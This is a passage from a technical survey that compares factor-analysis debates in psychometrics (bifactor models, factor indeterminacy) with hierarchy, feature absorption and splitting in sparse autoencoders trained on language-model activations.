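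BIC gets worse at rejecting the bifactor model as the sample grows, because any real difference in fit grows in proportion to the sample and eventually outweighs the penalty for extra parameters. The bifactor model has eight more parameters, so its extra penalty is eight times the natural logarithm of the sample size. When the models left out a loading of 0.3, the penalty was 68 with 5,000 people, and the bifactor model improved the fit by only about 34 on the same scale. With 40,000 people, the penalty was 85 and the improvement was about 170. The bifactor model did fit these data more closely, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that a general factor was the reason, since the data came from three correlated factors and one extra loading.

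Critics of p also question the estimates. According to Bonifay and colleagues, p-factor studies disagree markedly about which disorders load most strongly on p, and their group factors often have low reliability and zero or negative loadings. They argue that researchers have mistaken repeated good fit for replication. A model that fits almost any data will fit again in the next study, even if p means something different there.

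Some researchers now give less weight to model fit. Waldman et al. (2023), in *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology*, compare how reliably different models measure their factors and propose other criteria for choosing among them. In *A longitudinal investigation of the relationship between dimensional psychopathology, gray matter structure, and dementia status in older adulthood*, a bifactor model fitted best, but the researchers chose a higher-order model because its loadings were all positive and more precise, and its factors were more reliable.

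This is not a rejection of p, since the higher-order model also has a general factor. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* compares people's p scores under different models and relates them to risk factors, to test whether the choice of model matters in practice. If the scores barely change, researchers can study who has high p and what predicts it without first settling the dispute about fit. But stable scores would not show that p is a cause, since an average of all symptoms would also be stable.

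### When data determine a hierarchy

The models so far assume that the analyst knows which tests belong to which group. *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2025) examines when the analyst can determine the groups, and any subgroups, from the data.

Uncorrelated factors can be arranged in a tree, with all the variables loading on a general factor at the top. Each factor has either no factors below it or at least two, which divide its variables between them without overlap. For example, 16 variables might load on a general factor, with three narrower factors below it taking variables 1–8, 9–12 and 13–16. The first of these might have two factors below it, taking variables 1–4 and 5–8. The bifactor model is the special case with only two layers.

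The rule against a single factor below another is needed because of rotational indeterminacy. If a factor had only one below it, an analyst could rotate the two together without changing the correlations or breaking the pattern of zeros. Two or more lower factors prevent this because each must have zero loadings on the others' variables.

Every factor also needs at least three variables, and a factor with others below it needs at least seven. The six-test example has one variable too few, which also explains why we had to set the two abilities' loadings on g equal. Thurstone's nine tests meet this requirement.

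Qiao and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, no other tree with the same number of factors gives the same correlations, and the loadings are unique except for their signs. Their method for finding the tree starts with the general factor, chooses the factors below it using a criterion that balances fit against complexity, and repeats this for each new factor until none divides further. As the sample grows, the probability that the method recovers the true tree approaches 1.

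However, the conditions exclude the ordinary higher-order model. The theorem requires that no column of loadings be a weighted sum of the others. In the table for the six tests, the general column is 1.22 times the sum of the two group columns. The general column is also a weighted sum of the group columns in every other higher-order model whose general factor acts only through the narrower ones, however many tests there are. Qiao and colleagues describe their conditions as mild because almost all possible loadings satisfy them, but the exceptions include the loadings implied by the higher-order model, a theory that many psychologists hold.

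The Schmid–Leiman transformation has the opposite limitation. Researchers searching for a hierarchy often rotate the narrower factors obliquely, analyse the correlations among them and then apply the transformation. The resulting loadings are always proportional, so this method can miss a bifactor structure whose loadings are not. An analyst who does not know how the general factor acts therefore cannot rely on either method alone. Even when the new theorem applies, it identifies the best tree on the assumption that the data came from a tree, so it does not rule out correlated factors or overlapping bonds that would produce similar correlations.

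### General factors across language models

Researchers have begun to fit these factor models to AI benchmark results. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures using more than 4,000 language models' answers to six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. They chose a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor per benchmark.

To guard against overfitting, they tested each factor model's predictions on held-out answers. A bifactor model with correlated group factors had the best RMSEA, 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary bifactor model. But it scored 0.77 at predicting which answers would be correct, while the ordinary bifactor model scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with six uncorrelated factors had the worst RMSEA, 0.09, yet also scored 0.95 on prediction. The held-out answers therefore support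 separate factors for the benchmarks more clearly than a general factor. Many of the 4,000 models that took the benchmarks are also variants of a few originals, so they are not independent test-takers.

A general factor can still be useful for prediction. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a modified bifactor model on data from 65 language models and 163 tasks. They could predict a new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

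In both studies, the general factor describes differences between language models and need not correspond to any component inside one of them. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models reliably score higher on it, but size is a property of a whole network. Each model has one score on this factor regardless of the text it reads, so evidence for a broad feature inside a network would have to come from how the network's activations vary across tokens.

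## Hierarchies among neural-network features

If a language model has a broad feature for "dog", that feature should be active whenever a text mentions a labrador, a poodle or any other dog. An SAE could represent this hierarchy with one latent for "dog" and one for each breed. In practice, SAEs often break such hierarchies up, because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty regardless of how the network represents dogs.

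### Splitting and absorption

Suppose that "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and that "labrador", meaning whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs, has the direction (0, 1). Each has the value 1 when present, and "labrador" occurs only with "dog". The activation is then (1, 1) for a labrador and (1, 0) for any other dog. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Penalty for a labrador | Penalty for another dog |
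|---|---|---|
| "Dog" at (1, 0) and "labrador" at (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| "Dog" at (1, 0) and "labrador" at (0.71, 0.71) | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 | 1 |

In the second dictionary, the "labrador" latent includes the "dog" direction, so the "dog" latent doesn't have to activate on labradors. This effect, called feature absorption, is easy to miss because every token that activates the "dog" latent is still about a dog. In feature splitting, the SAE has a latent for every breed, each of which includes the "dog" direction, so it no longer needs a general "dog" latent.

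An SAE needs extra latents to represent compounds like "blue square" (nine instead of six in the earlier example). Absorption requires no extra latents, so it can happen in an SAE with exactly one latent per feature.

Training can also reach the second dictionary in small steps. Suppose the "dog" latent falls to 1 − δ on labradors and the "labrador" latent supplies the missing δ. The "labrador" latent's direction becomes (δ, 1), rescaled to length 1, and its value becomes √(1 + δ²). The total penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for dictionaries whose directions can have any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

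They also trained SAEs on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the narrower feature's latent absorbed the broader feature, while the latents for the other two were unaffected. Absorption was partial when the hierarchy was less strict. For example, when the narrow feature appeared without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature's latent was 1.00 when that feature was alone and 0.67 when both were present.

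### First letters

Looking for absorption in a real model requires a hierarchy known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, since every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect each letter from the model's activations. They then looked for matching latents in published SAEs.

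One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most of these words but not to "short", although the probe detected the letter and the model could spell the word. Instead, a different latent that responded to variants of "short" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally did.

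Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than doing the same to any other latent. Removing the probe's direction from the latent beforehand eliminated most of this effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that the latent had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the letter's main latents are all inactive, the probe is correct, and a single other latent has a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. They also found ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l". This is less of a problem because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

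*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the description of absorption as a child feature taking over from its parent. None of the absorbing latents it examined was a special case of the parent latent, and each absorbed only about 1% of the tokens that the parent missed. It concludes that absorption occurs where two concepts overlap and the SAE uses the more specific one. The lack of nesting is unsurprising, since a latent that is active where the parent is inactive can't be a special case of it. The paper also shows that a parent latent can be inactive for reasons other than absorption. For Indonesian verbs with either of two common prefixes, the parent latents missed 84 and 243 words that the probe classified correctly, but only 1 and 6 of these misses were absorption. The paper attributes the rest to the model's weak encoding of the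 first letter.

### Dorrell's condition

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains both faults with a single condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis covers the reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty, but not how an encoder computes the code.

In the simplest case, two latents, d and e, have directions at an angle θ. Suppose we subtract a small fraction δ of e's value from d's value on every token, and add δ times d's direction to e's direction. The reconstruction stays the same. If e is active only when d is, d's value also stays non-negative, so the change is allowed. It lowers d's penalty by δ for each unit of e's value, but it also lengthens e's direction by about δ cos θ, and rescaling that direction to length 1 raises e's penalty by the same amount. The net reduction is δ(1 − cos θ), so a dictionary in which one latent is active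 only when another is can always be improved, unless the two have the same direction.

If e is sometimes active without d, the subtraction would make d negative on those tokens. To prevent this, we can add a constant to d on every token and cancel it in the SAE's offset, but this raises the penalty everywhere. The change then brings no saving as long as

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest value of e while d is off) / (average value of e)

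Dorrell's full condition applies this reasoning to all the other latents at once. Write z̄ₑ for the average value of latent e. Then for every latent d,

(1 − cos θ_d1, 1 − cos θ_d2, …) ∈ conv{ (z₁/z̄₁, z₂/z̄₂, …) : z_d = 0 }

The right-hand side lists the values of the other latents, each divided by its average, for every token on which d is off. "Conv" stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of these lists. The angles between d and the other latents must match one of these weighted averages.

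In the first dictionary in the table, "labrador" is 0 on every token where "dog" is off. Every weighted average of these values is also 0, so the condition would hold only if cos θ were 1. It fails because the two directions are perpendicular. In the second dictionary, the latents are never active together. If labradors make up 2% of tokens, the "labrador" latent reaches 50 times its average while the "dog" latent is off, and 1 − cos θ is 0.29, so the condition holds. Absorption and splitting both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

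Independent sparse features usually satisfy the condition easily. A feature that has a fixed value on 5% of tokens and is zero elsewhere reaches 20 times its average, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies it may still not be optimal. A related condition applies to features that have no latent. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", it must mix some of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent, which is called hedging.

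### Why splitting continues

Latents keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on a token, a single new latent along their sum would give the same reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty, as with "blue square". With unlimited latents, the optimum can therefore be one latent per token in the training data.

Fewer latents are enough if several activations lie on the same ray, a straight line outwards from the SAE's offset. Activations close enough to the offset need no latent at all. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped two-dimensional data, only four were ever active, one for each arm. But "labrador" probably gives a slightly different activation in every sentence, so a wide enough dictionary could split it into labradors in adverts, labradors in novels and so on. The number of latents at which this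 splitting stops depends on the activations and the penalty, and need not match the number of concepts the network uses.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the two-latent version of the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, giving roughly 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on text from the SAE's training distribution. Including less frequent latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

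The test is lenient, because a single token on which e is active and d is off can be enough for a pair to pass. To check that pairs could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and other kinds of text. He found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10, but none at layers 7 and 9. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not.

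One of the violating latents in the French text normally responds to foreign words in English sentences, such as "résumé". In French it was active so widely that it was on whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" was on. The two had seldom been active together on English text.

Ordinary English is full of hierarchies, since every labrador is a dog and every "short" starts with S. The training objective therefore explains the lack of strict hierarchies among this SAE's common latents better than the network does. The spelling experiments support this, because the probe could still detect the letter S in "short" when the main latent did not activate. The lack of hierarchies in the dictionary is not evidence of whether the network's own representation is hierarchical, since the objective would favour mutually exclusive latents in both cases.

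### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up their reconstruction errors:

Σₘ ‖h − (D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ + c)‖²

Here m takes a series of increasing values, and D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ contain only the first m latents. If the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", its squared error on a labrador is 1 when the "dog" latent is active and 2 when it is inactive. Absorption still makes the full code sparser, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

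Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using five nested dictionaries of which the smallest had 2,048 latents. They compared them with standard BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

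The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating individual concepts, and most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, but they took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still responded to the name.

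Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests them on artificial hierarchies. Suppose the dictionary contains "dog" at (1, 0) and "labrador" at (0, 1), so that a labrador, which has both features, is at (1, 1). The procedure then finds both latents. But if the dictionary also contains a latent at (0.71, 0.71), the procedure chooses that one first because it fits a labrador best, and nothing is left for "dog" to fit. Choosing latents in sequence therefore prevents absorption only if training also produces the right dictionary, which may be one reason these SAEs recovered features poorly in SynthSAEBench.

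Neither design specifies which narrow latents belong under which broad one. A simple rule is to call one latent the child of another if it is active only when the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao and Thai, 2026) shows that this rule often pairs latents with unrelated meanings. In Dorrell's French example, for instance, the rule would make "as" and "like" a kind of foreign word. The paper's SAE adds to this rule a requirement that parent and child be linked in how they reconstruct the activation. It learns more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs and performs competitively on several standard benchmarks.

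A researcher can also look for a hierarchy after training an ordinary SAE. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* does this for SAEs trained on vectors that represent whole documents. It groups latents that tend to be active together into "feature families" of related concepts. These families depend on which topics occur together in the documents as well as on how the model represents those topics.

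### Discovered or imposed?

Bussmann and colleagues describe the hierarchy in Matryoshka SAEs as "imposed". The order of the latents is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network, because the objective would put generally useful latents first even if the network's features had no hierarchy. Similarly, fitting a bifactor model can produce a general factor from data generated by correlated factors alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the Matryoshka constraint does not guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

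The absorption scores are better evidence, because the first-letter labels came from spelling and weren't used to train the SAEs. The model can spell, so it must represent first letters somehow. A Matryoshka SAE that keeps a general latent for each letter has recovered something that the ordinary SAE obscured. This supports only the individual broad latents for which an independent test exists. It doesn't show that the rest of the hierarchy, or the choice of five levels, matches anything in the network.

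### A failed prediction

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when an SAE will represent a family of concepts by a single shared direction, so that the narrow features disappear into the broad one. *HiPACE* calls this absorption, but Chanin and colleagues use that term for the reverse.

In their model, each child, such as "apple" or "pear", has the direction v + αrᵢ. The vector v is the shared "fruit" direction, the rᵢ are perpendicular to it and to one another, and α measures how distinctive the children are. Suppose k children are active at once, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

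λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. With one active child there is no threshold, because the "fruit" latent saves nothing. This limits what the theory can predict about single words, since a word like "apple" normally names only one fruit.

Losses calculated on simulated data closely matched the formula, which mainly confirms the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on such data, the switch occurred where predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

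They then tested the theory on a public SAE for Pythia-160M, using 50 families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges words in nested categories. The theory predicted that families with a higher threshold would less often share a single strongest latent. They wrote down the test in advance and set the pass mark at a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The observed correlation was +0.41. It was +0.12 in another part of the same model and +0.49 in a larger model. The prediction also failed at other layers and with other ways of estimating the shared direction.

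Family size explains much of the positive correlation. Zhang and colleagues replaced k with the number of words in a family, which gives small families higher thresholds. Small families also share a strongest latent more often by chance. After they corrected for chance, the correlations were close to zero, so the results no longer contradicted the theory but didn't support it either.

After this failure, they developed a new measure that compares how closely the SAE's directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of its members. They chose the measure's details using the original families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. Controlling for family size, the correlations were −0.605 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families at layer 11. Neither result appeared in groups of unrelated words.

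This second test fairly tested the new measure, which seems to reflect something about real word families. The test is weaker support for the theory, because the researchers chose the measure after the original prediction had failed. In another experiment, adding a family's shared direction to the model's activations made the category's name more likely, but adding the children's directions had the same median effect, so the experiment could not distinguish the broad concept from the narrow ones.

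### The geometry of nested concepts

Researchers can also look for a hierarchy in the network's own vectors instead of an SAE's. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the causal inner product to concepts without natural opposites, such as "animal". They predicted that subtracting a broad concept's vector from a narrower one's would give a vector perpendicular to the broad one. In the labrador example, "labrador" minus "dog" is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "dog". They also predicted that alternatives such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish" would form a simplex, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron with one corner per alternative. The first version of the paper (2024) reports that estimates for 957 WordNet concepts in the language model Gemma agreed with the theory.

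*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found a similar pattern at every layer it examined. The average cosine between a broad concept and a narrow one was about 0.72, and their difference was nearly perpendicular to the broad concept. The labrador example has almost the same geometry, with a cosine of 0.71 between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

Critics object that meaningless concepts can produce the same results. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that randomly chosen sets of words also form simplices, because points in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom lie between one another. After whitening, even the vectors of an untrained model had the same geometry as those of a trained one. The post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* also reports that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular,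 although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

A short calculation shows why nested random concepts can pass the perpendicularity test. Suppose that n words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Let p be the average of all n words and q the average of any m of them. Then

q · p = 1/n = p · p

so (q − p) · p = 0. The difference is exactly perpendicular to the broad concept, whatever the words mean. The cosine between the two concepts is √(m/n), which is 0.71 if the narrow concept contains half the words. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but the calculation shows that nesting alone can create the pattern.

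*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) partly answers the critics by pairing narrow concepts with the wrong broad ones, as if "dog" were a kind of vehicle. In Gemma, the difference between the narrow and broad concepts was close to perpendicular to the broad one for true pairs, but not for mismatched pairs. This shows that not just any two concepts would pass, but averaging could still explain the result for true pairs, because the mismatched pairs are no longer nested. The concept directions also picked out category members that were not used to estimate them. This result better separates real categories from random ones, because a direction estimated from random words should not do the same.

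The same paper repeated the analysis on word vectors calculated only from how often words occur together. The true pairs were again nearly perpendicular and the mismatched pairs were not. A language model could therefore acquire this geometry from the statistics of its training text, without any mechanism that treats "dog" as a kind of animal.

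## Why a known factor model leaves the scores undetermined

Disputes about rotation and hierarchy concern loadings and factor correlations. Even when an analyst knows all of these exactly, the test scores do not determine any one person's value on a factor. This problem, called factor indeterminacy, arises even with a single factor, where there are no axes to rotate, and testing more people does not reduce it. Similarly, knowing an SAE's dictionary may not be enough to tell which latents should be active on a token.

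### Six equations and nine unknowns

One person's scores on p tests give p equations, x = Λξ + ε. The unknowns are that person's scores on the m common factors and p unique factors, p + m in total. The bifactor model of the six tests has a general factor and two group factors, so it gives six equations in nine unknowns.

For a single pupil, any level of general ability is possible, as long as the unique factors account for the rest of the pupil's test scores. Across all pupils, each factor must also have a variance of 1, the correlations the model specifies with the tests and the other factors, and no correlation with the unique factors. Infinitely many sets of factor scores still meet all these requirements.

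It helps to start with the best linear estimate of the factors, which is the weighted sum of test scores that correlates most highly with each factor:

ξ̂ = ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹x

Write ρ² for the squared correlation between a factor and its best estimate. Peeters gives these values as the diagonal entries of

Φ − (Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹

The best estimate of the six tests' general factor is 0.18 times the sum of their scores, and ρ² is 0.67. Here ρ² equals omega hierarchical because the estimate is proportional to the total score.

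If all the factors, including the unique ones, are uncorrelated, their ρ² values add up to exactly p, because they are the diagonal entries of a projection onto a p-dimensional space. For the six tests, ρ² is 0.67 for the general factor, 0.45 for each of the two group factors and 0.74 for each of the six unique factors, for a total of 6. Six tests carry enough information to determine six quantities, but the model has nine factors, so the tests can't fully determine them all.

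### Guttman's construction

In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman showed how to build alternative versions of a factor. Let s be any variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of all the tests. Two versions of the factor are then

ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s

ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s

The estimate ξ̂ has variance ρ², so each version has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as the model requires. Adding s doesn't change the correlations with the tests, because s is unrelated to them. With several factors, the analyst needs one such variable per factor and has to mix them so that the factors also have the correlations the model specifies. The unique factors are then the remainder, x − Λξ′. Both versions reproduce every test score exactly and satisfy every assumption of the model.

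The correlation between the two versions is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or

2ρ² − 1

This is the lowest correlation that any two versions of the factor can have. It is zero when ρ² is 0.5, so two versions can be uncorrelated even though each correlates at 0.71 with the same best estimate.

The table gives both measures for the six tests. The last column is the share of pupils who are above average in one version and below average in the other, if the factors are Gaussian.

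| Factor | ρ² | Minimum correlation, 2ρ² − 1 | Pupils on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal or arithmetical ability, correlated factors | 0.85 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Verbal or arithmetical ability, uncorrelated factors | 0.79 | 0.58 | 30% |
| General factor | 0.67 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Verbal or arithmetical group factor | 0.45 | −0.10 | 53% |

A pupil with exactly average scores on all six tests and an s of 1 has a general ability of 0.57 in one version and −0.57 in the other. For the group factors, the two versions disagree about more than half the pupils.

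The general factor and the group factors are the least determined, and more tests of the same kinds would help only up to a point. Suppose a psychologist gave so many verbal and arithmetic tests that each pupil's verbal and arithmetical abilities were known exactly. The general factor would still have only those two abilities as indicators, each with a loading of 0.775. Its ρ² would be 0.75, and two versions of it could correlate as low as 0.50. For a group factor, ρ² would be 0.625, and two versions could correlate as low as 0.25. To determine these factors better, the psychologist would need tests of other abilities that the general factor also affects.

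Spearman's own factor is much better determined. With loadings that approximately reproduce his 1904 table, ρ² is 0.95 and the minimum correlation is 0.90. Classics, one of the six measures, has a loading of 0.96 and would give a ρ² of 0.92 on its own.

### From Wilson to Maraun

When the mathematician Edwin Wilson read Spearman's *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he discovered that more than one constructed variable could serve as g. He tried to explain this to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. He published the point in his 1928 review of the book. In the 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. According to Peeters, Guttman extended this work to correlated factors and supplied the numerical index. The subject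 then received little attention until Peter Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang revived it in the 1970s.

The way psychologists name factors gives their side of the dispute a strong argument. An analyst calls a factor "verbal" because of its loadings, but ξ′ and ξ″ have the same loadings. If two versions of the verbal group factor can correlate at −0.10, we cannot tell from the loadings which one the name refers to. This problem remains even if the analyst never calculates factor scores.

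The variable s only has to be unrelated to the tests, so it could be a random number drawn for each pupil. One version of the verbal group factor would then correlate more strongly with the random numbers (0.74) than with its best estimate from the tests (0.67).

Other psychometricians took examples like this to show that Guttman's index was the wrong measure. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, argued that a factor is "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view there is one general factor, which nobody can observe exactly, and comparing it with artificial rivals makes no sense in terms of probability theory. He wanted to return to the older measures, which he thought had no disturbing implications. For the general factor of the six tests, the correlation between the factor and its estimate is 0.82, which sounds far better than Guttman's minimum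 of 0.34, although either number can be calculated from the other.

The statistician David Bartholomew developed this position in the 1980s, treating factor indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity. Before the tests, a pupil's general ability has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. After the tests, the distribution is narrower, centred on the best estimate with variance 1 − ρ². For a pupil with average scores on all six tests, general ability lies between −1.12 and 1.12 with 95% probability. On Bartholomew's view, a psychologist can report this range without having to explain anything further.

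*The normal linear factor model*, a later textbook chapter by Bartholomew, Knott and Moustaki (2011), attributes the confusion to the way people write the model. The chapter describes two stages. First, a person is selected from the population. Then that person's test scores are drawn from a distribution that depends on their factor values. Writing the model as a single equation, x = Λξ + ε, blurs the difference between a random variable and the value it takes for one person. By the time a pupil has sat the tests, their ability has a definite value, however uncertain we are about it.

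Michael Maraun rejected this account in 1996, in the lead article of a journal issue on the dispute. He argued that the model's equations are the only criterion for being a common factor. If infinitely many variables meet it, all of them are common factors, and there is no single true one to be uncertain about. He thought the opposing camp's picture of the factor as a hidden thing came from metaphor, not from the model. He later extended the attack to latent variable models in general. *Myths and confusions* (Maraun, 2003), an unpublished manuscript, lists among its myths the idea that such a model is a detector.

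One reply in the 1996 issue was that this argument would invalidate almost all of psychological measurement, including the models behind modern standardised tests. The reply's alternative was to define a factor by a whole domain of behaviour. The tests a pupil takes are then a sample of all the tests that could belong to the domain, and the factor is what the entire domain would reveal. This answers Maraun on his own terms, because it provides a criterion that only one variable can meet. However, psychologists would have to specify the domain, which they seldom do.

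Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem. The best estimate cannot be the factor, because it breaks the model's assumptions. For the general factor of the six tests, the estimate has a variance of 0.67 instead of 1, and it correlates with the estimated unique factors.

The two camps agree on all the numbers but disagree about whether anything besides the model singles out one version of the factor. If general ability exists in pupils independently of the tests, Bartholomew's account is correct, and other evidence about the pupils could reduce the uncertainty. Maraun is right that a well-fitting factor model does not show that such an ability exists, so his argument is strongest against psychologists who infer a factor's existence from good fit alone.

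### Many indicators and few factors

Piaggio's result offers a way out for factors with enough tests. If n tests load λ on a single factor, then

ρ² = nλ² / (1 − λ² + nλ²)

With loadings of 0.8, ten tests give a ρ² of 0.95 and a minimum correlation of 0.89 between two versions of the factor scores. Weak tests can also determine the scores closely if there are enough of them. With loadings of only 0.3, ten tests allow two versions that are practically uncorrelated, but a hundred tests raise the minimum correlation to 0.82 and a thousand raise it to 0.98.

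Peeters proves a general version for several correlated factors. As the number of observed variables grows without limit, ρ² approaches 1 for every factor and all versions of a factor become indistinguishable. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The number of factors stays finite.
- Each factor keeps a fixed share of the variables as indicators.
- The nonzero loadings, measured relative to the unique variances, do not shrink towards zero.
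- No column of loadings is a weighted sum of the others.

The factors need not be Gaussian. Under these assumptions, growth without limit is also necessary, because every variable has some unique variance, so a finite number of them always leaves some uncertainty. If some variables have no unique variance, a few can be enough. For example, a test that depended only on one factor would determine that factor exactly. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* gives conditions under which finitely many variables determine a factor, including cases where some of them have no unique variance.

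Peeters concludes that the factor model may be unsuitable for traditional questionnaires, which have few items per factor, and much better suited to data with thousands of measurements per case, such as high-resolution images. He warns against forcing many loadings to zero during estimation, because this removes indicators and makes the factors less determined. He prefers to estimate all the loadings first and then rotate them towards simple structure.

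His conclusions about layered models are less encouraging. In a higher-order model, the narrow factors serve as the indicators, or "tests", for the broader factors above them. Each layer must have fewer factors than the one below for the data to identify it, so each step up leaves fewer indicators. Peeters argues by a thought experiment that a tall enough stack will usually reach a layer whose factors have the same distribution after seeing the data as before. In variational autoencoders, neural networks that generate data from random hidden variables, researchers call this posterior collapse and usually blame the training method. Peeters regards it as factor indeterminacy.

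The general factor of the six tests illustrates the argument, since it has only two narrower factors beneath it and its ρ² cannot exceed 0.75. This limit doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's last condition excludes higher-order models, in which the general factor's loadings are a weighted sum of the group factors' loadings.

The argument concerns models in which each layer generates the one below and adds new random variation. A language model normally calculates each layer's activations from earlier ones without adding randomness, so the argument does not imply that features become harder to determine in its later layers. Peeters himself recommends calculating higher layers from lower ones. He would use a single generative layer with very many observed variables and calculate any broader quantities from its factors.

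### More latents than dimensions

Peeters's theorem requires far fewer factors than variables. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 coordinates per token, so a layer that represented only ten features would meet this condition, and each feature could have hundreds of indicators. But an SAE for this model may have 4,096 latents, more than five times the number of coordinates.

The rule that the values of ρ² add up to p shows how serious this is. Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions contained 4,096 uncorrelated features and no noise. The average ρ² would be 768/4,096, or 0.19, and the average minimum correlation between two versions of a feature would be −0.63. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder recovered half of each feature's variance, which fits the same rule.

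However, a decoder that exploited sparsity recovered about 95% in that example. In the linear figures, any variable with the right variances and correlations counts as an acceptable version of a feature. Also requiring each feature to be zero on most tokens would rule out most of Guttman's alternatives, because adding random variation to a zero gives a nonzero value. An SAE therefore has to rely on sparsity to determine the feature values, as Peeters's theorem relies on extra indicators.

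It can do so under certain conditions. Suppose that only 40 of the 4,096 latents may be active on a token. If we knew which 40, we would have 768 equations for 40 unknowns, which is more than enough. The difficulty is that a different set of 40 might reconstruct the activation equally well. If two codes z and z′ give the same reconstruction, then

D(z − z′) = 0

and z − z′ has at most 80 nonzero entries. The code is therefore unique if every set of 80 dictionary directions is linearly independent.

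SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so directions that are nearly dependent also cause trouble. Researchers in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, use a stronger condition called the restricted isometry property:

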